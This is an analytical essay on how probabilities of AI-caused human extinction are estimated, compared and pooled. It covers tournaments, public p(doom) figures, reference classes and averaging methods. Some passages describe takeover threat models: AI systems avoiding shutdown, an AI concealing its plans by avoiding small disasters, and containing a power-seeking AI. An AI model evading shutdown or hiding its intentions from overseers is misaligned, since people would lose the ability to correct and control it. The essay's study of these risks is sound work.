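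They then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems that could operate by themselves and avoid being shut down. In a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the participants expected the answer to narrow this gap by only about 1.2 points on average. The institute found other questions that mattered more to one person. It gives the example of a concerned forecaster at 25% and a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the forecast to 6.2%, and otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. But an answer that changes one side's forecast may not narrow the gap if it also moves the other side's in the same direction.

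Most of the disagreement was about questions that won't be settled by 2030. The groups disagreed about how long AI will take to far surpass humans, how often AIs will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct when humans arrived on most continents.

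The groups were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader range of harms from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. The sceptics' figure was 250 times their forecast for 2100. The longer horizon and the milder outcomes both contributed to that increase, but the results don't separate their effects.

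The groups disagreed about when superhuman AI would arrive, so asking for the risk given its arrival would probably have brought their forecasts closer together. A gap would have remained, because their other three disagreements are about what happens after arrival. We also can't infer how common either view is from these 22 people, because the institute chose them for their disagreement.

### Four public statements

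The estimates that reach the news come from individuals, who choose which question to answer. Of the four recent statements below, one is from *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), published in TIME. Geoffrey Irving wrote it after working at OpenAI and DeepMind and serving as chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The other three are from Scribner's explainer, where p(doom) means the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.

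| | Estimate | Outcome | Condition | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, August 2026 | 10–20% | p(doom) | None stated | None stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher | 99.99% | p(doom) | None stated | None stated |
| Yann LeCun | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) | None stated | None stated |

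Irving also writes that what we do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. The deaths themselves could come much later, so his 50% is compatible with Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade.

Irving and Hinton do seem to disagree. Everyone dying is one kind of existential catastrophe, so Irving must put the chance of existential catastrophe at 50% or more, and Hinton puts it at 20% or less. But according to Doyle, Hinton earlier gave 10% to 20% for extinction within thirty years. If he still had that deadline in mind, the two could agree on the risk over that period, but only if Irving placed most of his 50% after the 2050s. Neither claims precision. Hinton calls such numbers gut feeling, and Irving says his reflects fundamental debates he doesn't expect anyone to resolve in time.

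Irving and Yampolskiy probably disagree too, but their figures don't prove it. Irving could think that humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct and a 49% chance of surviving under permanent AI rule. Yampolskiy's figure also varies. Field gives it as 99% rather than 99.99%, which raises humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred.

LeCun only ranks the risk from AI below the risk of a nuclear holocaust. Someone who put a nuclear holocaust at 5% could agree with him and put AI at 1%, but someone who put it at 0.1% would have to put AI below 0.1%. Field describes LeCun's p(doom) as effectively zero, which is a stronger claim than the ranking.

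None of the four gave p(doom|TAI), but Irving's must be at least 50%, his overall figure, because dividing that figure by the probability that TAI arrives can't lower it. If he thought TAI was 80% likely to arrive, his p(doom|TAI) would be 62.5%.

### Who chooses to work on the problem

Irving's 50% was also the typical answer from an audience at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what attendees thought before the event began. On a question adapted from Grace's survey, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and their mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% among AI researchers. The organisers had added "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. The organisers also acknowledge that the audience was self-selected, since people who dismiss the risk of extinction rarely go to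 a talk about it.

People who forecast AI progress select themselves in much the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which three quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Only 38% of Grace's AI authors gave 10% or more. The median participant's forecasts of scores on AI research benchmarks over the following year were mostly accurate, which is some reason to trust the group on the pace of progress but little reason to trust it on whether powerful AI would kill us.

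Selection into a career can have a large effect on survey results, even if nobody learns anything about the risk on the job. Suppose that out of 1,000 machine learning students, 100 put the risk of extinction at 50% and the other 900 put it at 5%. If half of the worried students and 5% of the others go into safety research, the new safety researchers will be 50 people who say 50% and 45 who say 5%. A survey would find a median of 50% among them, compared with 5% among all the students.

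The same process can make the people who build AI look too relaxed. Someone who thinks there is a good chance AI will kill everyone may never join an AI company, or may resign as Coxon did. A survey of authors at AI conferences then misses some of the most worried people. To separate selection from learning, researchers would have to survey the same people before they entered the field and again some years later.

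Surveys are better evidence of what experts believe than of how likely extinction is. AI Impacts points out that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers refutes that. But the survey can't show whether their median estimate of 5% is too high or too low. If today's training methods had a hidden flaw that made AI twice as dangerous, researchers would give the same answers until somebody found it.

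## Whether an event without precedent can have a probability

Calling the researchers' 5% too high or too low assumes that a correct figure exists. A fair coin has one, which anyone can check by tossing the coin a thousand times, but nobody can repeat the arrival of transformative AI and count the extinctions. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". It is a hunch, but it may also be a probability, depending on what probabilities are.

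### Frequencies, tendencies and credences

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes five concepts of probability and concludes that none of them covers every legitimate use of the word. On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. p(doom|TAI) would then be the share of arrivals of TAI that lead to extinction, and it has no value because there have been no arrivals. Strict frequentists have the same trouble with much more ordinary events. In an example from Arbital's *Probability interpretations*, they can say nothing rigorous about how likely Hillary Clinton was, in June 2016, to win that year's presidential election.

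A probability might instead be a physical tendency, or propensity. A radium atom has a certain tendency to decay within the next hour, even if it is the only one in existence. p(doom|TAI) could likewise be a real tendency of the world on the day TAI arrives, but we would still have to estimate its size. Physics gives us a half-life for radium, but no accepted theory lets us calculate the chance of extinction from a description of AI systems, companies and governments. If the way companies train their models already determines what those models will do, the tendency might even be 0% or 100%, and nobody would know which.

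Estimates also change too quickly to be measurements of a tendency. Arbital gives the example of a hypothetical prediction market that puts Clinton's chance of winning at 60% one day and 80% a week later, and argues that her real chance probably wouldn't change that fast. Such price movements are easier to understand as changes in what traders believe.

That leaves credences, which people can have about anything, including events that happen only once. Hubinger and Irving were reporting theirs. But anyone can have any credence, so we need some reason to prefer one to another.

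### What the betting argument requires

Some philosophers hoped that logic would determine how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey replied in 1926 that he could not discern any such logical relations between evidence and claims, and that other people disagreed about them. He and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently looked for a constraint on probabilities in people's willingness to bet.

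One way to measure a credence is by the price someone considers fair for a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. A woman who gives a 20% chance that humanity dies out by 2100 and a 90% chance that it doesn't will pay 20 cents for a ticket on extinction and 90 cents for a ticket on survival. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends $1.10 to get $1 back. A bookmaker who sells her both makes ten cents without knowing anything about AI. She can rule out such losses only if her credences obey the rules of probability, which here require the two to add up to 100%.

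De Finetti also used bets to explain conditional probability. A ticket on p(doom|TAI) costs q. It pays $1 if TAI arrives and kills everyone, pays nothing if TAI arrives and people survive, and returns the buyer's q if TAI never arrives. The buyer could get the same payments from an ordinary ticket on "TAI arrives and kills everyone" plus q tickets on "TAI never arrives". The two purchases should therefore cost the same:

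q = P(TAI and doom) + q × P(no TAI)

Solving for q gives P(TAI and doom) / P(TAI), the usual formula.

These rules allow a p(doom|TAI) of 0.001% or 99%, so they don't determine which estimate is right, but we can use them to find mistakes. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the American power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it gives a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The person would not have noticed the inconsistency if they had used only the words "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "more worrying".

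A real bet on extinction wouldn't reveal anybody's credence, because nobody could collect the winnings. A person who feared extinction would pay no more for a ticket than one who didn't. The bettors could reverse the payments, so that the worried person takes money now and repays more later if anybody is still alive, but ordinary differences in patience, or in how badly people need cash, would hide the difference in their credences. Someone who wants a 5% yearly return would normally consider $100 today as good as $163 in ten years. If she thinks humanity has a 10% chance of dying out by then, she should be willing to promise up to $181, since she sees only a 90% chance of having to repay. But a person with no fear of AI would make the same promise if she wanted a 6.1% return.

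The betting argument still holds despite this problem, because the bets only serve to expose a contradiction in someone's opinions. The woman who gave 20% and 90% contradicts herself whether or not the bets are ever paid.

### Starting from ignorance

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) that a person with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. Most people find that absurd, which he takes as a sign that they know quite a lot, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

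The 50% depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we know nothing else, the chance that a cube's side is under half a foot seems to be 1/2. But each face of such a cube has an area under a quarter of a square foot, and the maximum is one square foot, so the chance also seems to be 1/4. By the same reasoning about volume, it seems to be 1/8.

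The same thing happens with extinction. Dividing the future into "extinct" and "not extinct" gives extinction a probability of 50%, while dividing it into "extinct", "alive but powerless" and "alive and in charge" gives 33%. Counting Critch and Tsimerman's five kinds of extinction as separate possibilities alongside survival gives 83%. Total ignorance therefore doesn't imply any particular number, but Alexander doesn't need his 50%, because nobody is totally ignorant.

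### Choosing a reference class

Looking at similar cases is a more promising start. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of a reference class, a group of similar drivers such as everyone in the same city. The driver also belongs to other groups, such as people her age or owners of her model of car, and each has a different accident rate.

We can classify an event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that this difficulty affects versions of all the main views of probability, including the subjectivist one. Philosophers usually blame it on the frequency view and often consider it fatal to that view. Someone who demands only that credences be consistent may escape the problem, but then can't advise anyone on which consistent credences to hold.

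*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses several reference classes to estimate the risk of extinction from superhuman AGI. The table gives the results for the first fifty years after such AGI arrives. The averages give more weight to the figures Freitas-Groff found more credible.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals of a much more capable species | Share of other species or genera that die out | 0 | 6.7% | 67% |
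| Inventions that once seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.005% | 0.06% |

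Combining the classes in different ways gives probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The overall mean is about 4% or about 0.03%, depending on the type of mean used.

Even a single row contains several reference classes, which give different figures from the same extinctions. About half of all species of very large animals, including mammoths and giant sloths, died out shortly after humans arrived, so if the relevant class is "humans", the figure is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. The average across the roughly 450 species of primate is 0.1%.

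The row for inventions has a different weakness. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the observed frequency is zero, and the estimate depends on what one assumed before looking. With Freitas-Groff's assumption, the chance that the next threatening invention causes extinction, after n harmless ones, is

0.5 / (n + 1)

After ten inventions, that probability is 4.5%. An older rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives 1/(n + 2), or 8.3%. Someone also has to decide which inventions seemed threatening, and a longer list lowers the estimate.

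Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low number depends on. That seems right. These frequencies give little support to a probability of extinction above 50% unless one thinks AI will treat us much as humans treated mammoths. Anyone who rejects that comparison but still gives such a high number needs a separate argument that AI is unlike earlier cases, though there may be a good one.

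*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can find out which ways of grouping drivers predict well. More data would help much less in estimating p(doom|TAI), because the arrival of transformative AI is one case.

### What humanity's survival shows

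Alexander thinks we should start from a low probability that AI destroys the world, because the world has survived for eons. But if humanity had died out in 1962, no one would be discussing p(doom) now, so everyone who looks at the record finds that their species has survived, whether the past was safe or extremely dangerous.

Suppose humanity has survived ten dangerous inventions. On one theory, each had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and on another, each had a 20% chance. The probability of surviving all ten is 99% on the first theory and 11% on the second. If both theories seemed equally likely beforehand, our survival raises the probability of the first to 90%, and the expected risk from the next invention of this kind is about 2%. But if we take it as given that someone is alive to make the estimate, our survival is certain under both theories. They remain equally likely, and the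 expected risk is 10%.

Philosophers dispute whether humanity's survival so far is evidence that the risk of extinction is low, since no one could have observed extinction. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen would surely suspect that they had meant to miss, although he could never have observed his own death. This suggests that survival is at least some evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that survivorship bias had little effect on estimates of the risk from natural disasters, but humanity's record of surviving dangerous technologies is far shorter.

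Disasters that leave survivors are better evidence than the fact that humanity still exists, because people can record them. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, some should have killed a tenth of humanity by now, and none clearly has. This supports Alexander's claim that most technologies are safe, without relying on our own survival. But no earlier invention could outthink us, so neither kind of evidence is much use for estimating the risk from one that could.

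### Whether governments should use the numbers

None of this stops anyone from having a credence about extinction. The best-known critics of these estimates, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, largely agree with Alexander's earlier essay that unique events can have probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they object to basing government policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting open releases of AI models, owes them a justification that doesn't rest on beliefs they could reasonably reject. Forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI extinction risk.

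They argue against induction on the grounds that the proposed reference classes are uninformative about whether we will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus when she wrote her reply, answers that governments must often judge risks, such as nuclear escalation, that have hardly any precedents. She also describes Metaculus's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The forecasters gave it 34% in mid-December 2021, when *Foreign Policy* was describing an attack as unlikely, and 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

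This is a good example of useful judgement without an agreed reference class, but states have invaded their neighbours many times, and in this case the world could watch the troops gathering. Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate when they say the reference classes for AI are uninformative, since these at least show what someone must assume to reach a very high estimate. But a method that gives anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 can't justify a particular number to a sceptic, so this part of their argument is mostly right.

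The case against deduction is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a successful deduction is Sherlock Holmes giving himself a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect, having worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can do something similar for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development and how governments will respond to it. Growiec and Prettner's formula is a correct deduction, but someone still has to guess the probabilities that go into it. Alexander is right that people always use informal judgement to decide how far to trust a formal model, but that doesn't provide the missing model of AI development and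 government responses.

Most of the argument is therefore about judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the 2022 tournament, where the participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' reasons and found the same kind of speculation about superintelligence that anyone might offer.

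Two writers made similar complaints after Hubinger's post. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that when a safety lead at Anthropic says 10%, the public assumes the number is based on expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists in the Covid pandemic could study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has seen an AI cause an extinction. He wants people to give warnings without numbers. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock held pundits accountable by defining each prediction exactly, setting a deadline and waiting. This method can't confirm a prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. Harford also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but never asked whether people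 would want it in mainframes or in laptops.

Alexander's essay contains an answer to Gold. A probability describes how someone weighs the possible outcomes but doesn't measure how much they know. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads. Similarly, we answer "no" both when asked whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have examined, and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask. Some risk analysts would rather have forecasters report the amount of evidence alongside the estimate, as Lohn (2026) recommends in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*.

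Hubinger therefore did nothing illogical by giving a number, but his audience may not have understood it, and most people who saw his post had no way to ask him what he based it on. Gold accepts that such probabilities can be useful for comparing beliefs, so he and Alexander disagree mainly about what to say in public.

Dropping the numbers also makes claims harder to interpret. Alexander notes that reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", though the first would take extraordinary luck and the second would violate known physics. If Hubinger had written that extinction was "a real possibility", some readers would have understood 1% and others 40%. Numbers don't entirely prevent such confusion. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor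 think experts are turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. But Khan's remark puzzled experts only because she gave the number. If she had just said she was optimistic, nobody would have known that she put the risk at 15%.

Alexander's most ambitious argument doesn't carry over to extinction. He describes Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. Events to which they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader would do better with their figure than with a random one. He thinks we may as well call such a figure the chance of the event. That is convincing for impeachments and elections, where outcomes keep showing whether the team's figures are accurate, but it gives us no reason to think that anyone's figure for extinction is reliable in the same way.

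Narayanan and Kapoor are also less cautious about their own forecasts. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is too small to justify restrictions. They reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but someone who thinks the burden lies with companies that might endanger everyone could accept all their criticisms of the estimates and still want restrictions.

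The strongest objection to p(doom) estimates is that nobody has shown that any method of making them works. Governments shouldn't treat a p(doom) like an insurer's accident rate, and averaging many such guesses doesn't produce a measurement. But the number is still meaningful as a statement of what someone believes, and it is usually clearer than words.

### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past successes do little to justify a forecaster's probability for a rare event, because scores barely register mistakes about such events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that she never goes below 1%, even for something with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. To be 95% sure that the better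 forecaster had the better score, one would need around a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, one would need about a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because they assume that the two people answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. A simpler check is to count how many of the events happen. If someone gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and is right, about five should happen, but if the real chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will. Enough questions about rare events can therefore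 show whether someone inflates small risks, though we would still have to assume that the habit carries over to extinction.

The 2022 tournament allows a direct comparison because the same people answered short-range and long-range questions. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did so, in July 2025.

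This is only weak evidence in favour of the more worried experts, because both groups had also been too optimistic about green technology, and across all the questions superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. People's short-range accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so the record gives little reason to trust either the worried or the relaxed forecasters.

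Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such scores should be used cautiously to judge forecasts of disaster, because someone who gives extinction a zero chance every year will have a perfect record until it happens.

AI forecasters have the same limitation. In July 2026 several AI systems likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The test combines questions about data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction sites. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

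Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also notes that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, made forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with prediction-market prices when ForecastBench showed it those prices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* uses a different measure, from Metaculus. It estimates that the best AI systems score about 31 and the top professionals 36, and it expects AI to catch up.

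Whether human forecasters or AI systems are ahead matters little for extinction, because nobody has scored either on anything like it. Good Judgment complains that one of the harder-looking test questions was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Plenty of data bears on that question, and the answer arrives within weeks. Tetlock found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it, as Freitas-Groff notes, but people can't agree on the base rate for extinction. An AI that tends to copy market prices would have no informative price for extinction to copy, only other people's guesses.

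Tetlock himself, with Karger and Atanasov, argues in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### Smaller harms and early signs

Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, because people will be around to check them. The Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO dashboard includes forecasts of AI incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists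 at solving laboratory problems.

Even these forecasts would take a long time to test. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely help us choose between the two forecasts. We could check forecasts of more frequent harms, such as frauds and cyberattacks, much sooner.

We would also need a way to extrapolate from small harms to extinction. This works for asteroids because small and large rocks follow the same physics. For AI, titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the trend in deaths caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems people are worried about. An AI that planned to take over might even avoid causing small disasters so as not to put people on their guard.

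Another approach is to look for early events that would change people's minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would alter their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen. The team used these estimates to calculate how much learning the answer to each question could be expected to change a forecaster's estimate of extinction, so an event that would change it greatly but almost certainly won't happen scores low.

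Questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The most informative of these was whether AI systems would take basic powers away from many people, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year or keeping 5% of its adults from voting in a national election. It scored under 4% of the maximum. The highest-scoring question overall, at about 6%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. Eight people is a very small sample, but the low scores fit the adversarial collaboration, where questions for 2030 were also expected to settle little.

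Early events can still test the views behind an estimate. In Hickman's example, a relaxed person gives the cyberattack a 1% chance and a worried person gives it 80%. If it happens, an observer who had trusted them equally should favour the worried person's view of AI by 80 to 1. If the deadline passes without an attack, the observer should favour the relaxed person's view by 99 to 20, or about five to one. That would be strong evidence about who understands AI and cyberattacks. Judging what a cyberattack implies about human extinction would still be a matter of judgement, and the worried person's estimate of extinction would only rise from 10% to 10.2%.

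People may also misjudge how they will react. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as their questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates the way they said they would.

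## One number, an average or a range, and what a decision needs

A government that has to settle its AI policy before 2030 will have to do so before it knows whose forecasts are accurate. Suppose it asks five advisers for p(doom|TAI) and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. It can combine these into one figure in several ways. The last column of the table shows the result of each if the lowest answer is one in a million instead of 0.1%.

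| Method | Result | With one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23% | 23% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 6.1% | 1.6% |

The geometric mean of five numbers is the fifth root of their product. Odds are the probability of doom divided by the probability of survival, so a 20% probability of doom becomes odds of 0.25. The last row takes the geometric mean of the five odds and converts the result back into a probability.

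### When each average makes sense

The ordinary mean is correct if the answers are rival theories and the government thinks each is equally likely to be true. If it gives a 20% chance to one adviser's theory that the risk is 90%, that theory alone contributes 18 percentage points, so the government can't consistently put the risk below 18%, however confident the other four advisers are. Many people dislike letting one alarmed adviser dominate the result, but if 23% seems too high, the government should give that adviser's theory less weight.

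The median suits surveys because nobody can move it by exaggerating, but it ignores a lot of information. If the two most worried advisers raised their answers to 80% and 99%, the median would still be 5%.

The geometric mean of the probabilities is hard to defend here. For survival it gives 60%, so the chances of doom and survival add up to only 64% instead of 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds solves this problem, giving 6.1% for doom and 93.9% for survival.

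People defend the geometric mean of the odds for advisers who have all considered the same evidence and differ in judgement. It beat both the mean and the median in two large comparisons on past forecasts, though these contained no extinctions. It also gives the same result whether you pool the odds before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose all five advisers learn something that is twice as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Each doubles their odds, so the pooled odds double too, and the pooled probability rises from 6.1% to 11.6%. With the ordinary mean, averaging the five revised answers gives 28%, while revising the original average gives 38%. The mean gives 38% both ways only if the government also shifts weight towards the advisers whose theories made the evidence more likely, which it should do if it regards the advisers' views as rival theories.

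The drawback of pooling odds is that the result is sensitive to tiny probabilities. Changing the relaxed adviser's estimate from 0.1% to one in a million cuts the pooled risk by almost three quarters, yet nobody could tell from a track record which figure the adviser should have given.

### Whether most possible worlds are low-risk

One entry to the Future Fund's 2022 contest used this kind of averaging to argue that the risk is far lower than most people in the field believe. It drew on a survey of 42 readers of online forums about AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Assuming that someone builds AGI, they estimated the probability of each step in a chain adapted from Carlsmith's. Pooling the answers to each step and multiplying the results gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, close to the fund's own 15%.

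The author then treated the spread of answers for each step as a probability distribution. A computer picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers to get the risk in one possible world. It did this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of the odds gave a risk of 1.6%.

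The low figures come from the multiplication. Four draws of 60% followed by one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and a draw of 100% on the last step would leave it there. A single low draw is therefore enough to make a world fairly safe, even if all the others are high. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens. If a coin toss decided whether the universe had ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but it wouldn't be surprising to find none.

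That argument works for aliens because the question is how often we would see an empty universe. Someone deciding what to do about AI has to make one choice without knowing which world is real, so the right summary is the ordinary mean, which was 9.65% for the same 5,000 worlds. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a game in which the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so a bet that gains $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives only about 9%, and anyone who used it would turn down the bet. The author replied that either average was defensible and that the distribution mattered more than any summary of it. The point about the distribution is reasonable, but only the ordinary mean is defensible if the number is meant to guide a bet.

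Mixing different people's answers also lowered the result. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If one of the two answers is instead picked at random for each step, the average falls to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%, because nearly every mixture includes some of the 10% answers. Picking separately for each step assumes that a person's errors on different steps are independent, but someone who is too optimistic about alignment may well be too optimistic about containing a misaligned AI.

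The author checked this by multiplying each respondent's own answers together. The mean of the 42 totals was about 17.3%, roughly the risk that the essay set out to challenge, and the geometric mean of the odds was 2.3%. Mixing the answers therefore nearly halved the mean, and switching to the geometric mean then cut the result by a factor of six. The 1.6% also depended on a few very low answers. It rose to about 7% when the author removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

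### What the spread is good for

A planner can still learn something from the distribution. In the discussion, the author compared the planner to someone buying a house where the average fire risk is 10% a year. If the buyer learns that a bad electrician wired some of the houses, and that those have a 50% risk while the others have 1%, she should find out who wired hers before paying for expensive insurance.

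The same reasoning can put a value on research. Suppose a precaution removes all the risk from AI but does as much harm as a 10% chance of doom. If the risk is 15% whatever we learn, the planner should take the precaution, and more research won't change that. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 29%, the average is still 15%, but a planner who can find out which it is will take the precaution only if it is 29%. Her loss then averages 5.5%, midway between the 1% risk she accepts in one case and the 10% harm from the precaution in the other. Without finding out, she would take the precaution and lose 10%, so the research is worth as much as removing a 4.5% chance of doom.

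The essay recommended spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. Of the steps that could lead to loss of control, the answers on whether humans could contain a power-seeking AI best distinguished high-risk worlds from low-risk ones. Self-described experts and other respondents differed much only on this step.

However, respondents' different estimates do not necessarily correspond to different possible worlds that research could tell apart. Another commenter imagined two people who both put the probability of doom at 50%, one because they think it depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, and the other because they think alignment is either very easy or almost impossible and don't know which. Research could help only the second person, but both would give the same answer to the survey.

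### A set of probabilities instead of one

Some philosophers think it's a mistake to reduce thin evidence to a single number. They recommend an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities, such as everything from 1% to 50%. In the philosopher Adam Elga's example of thin evidence, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to be exactly 37% confident that the next object will be toothpaste.

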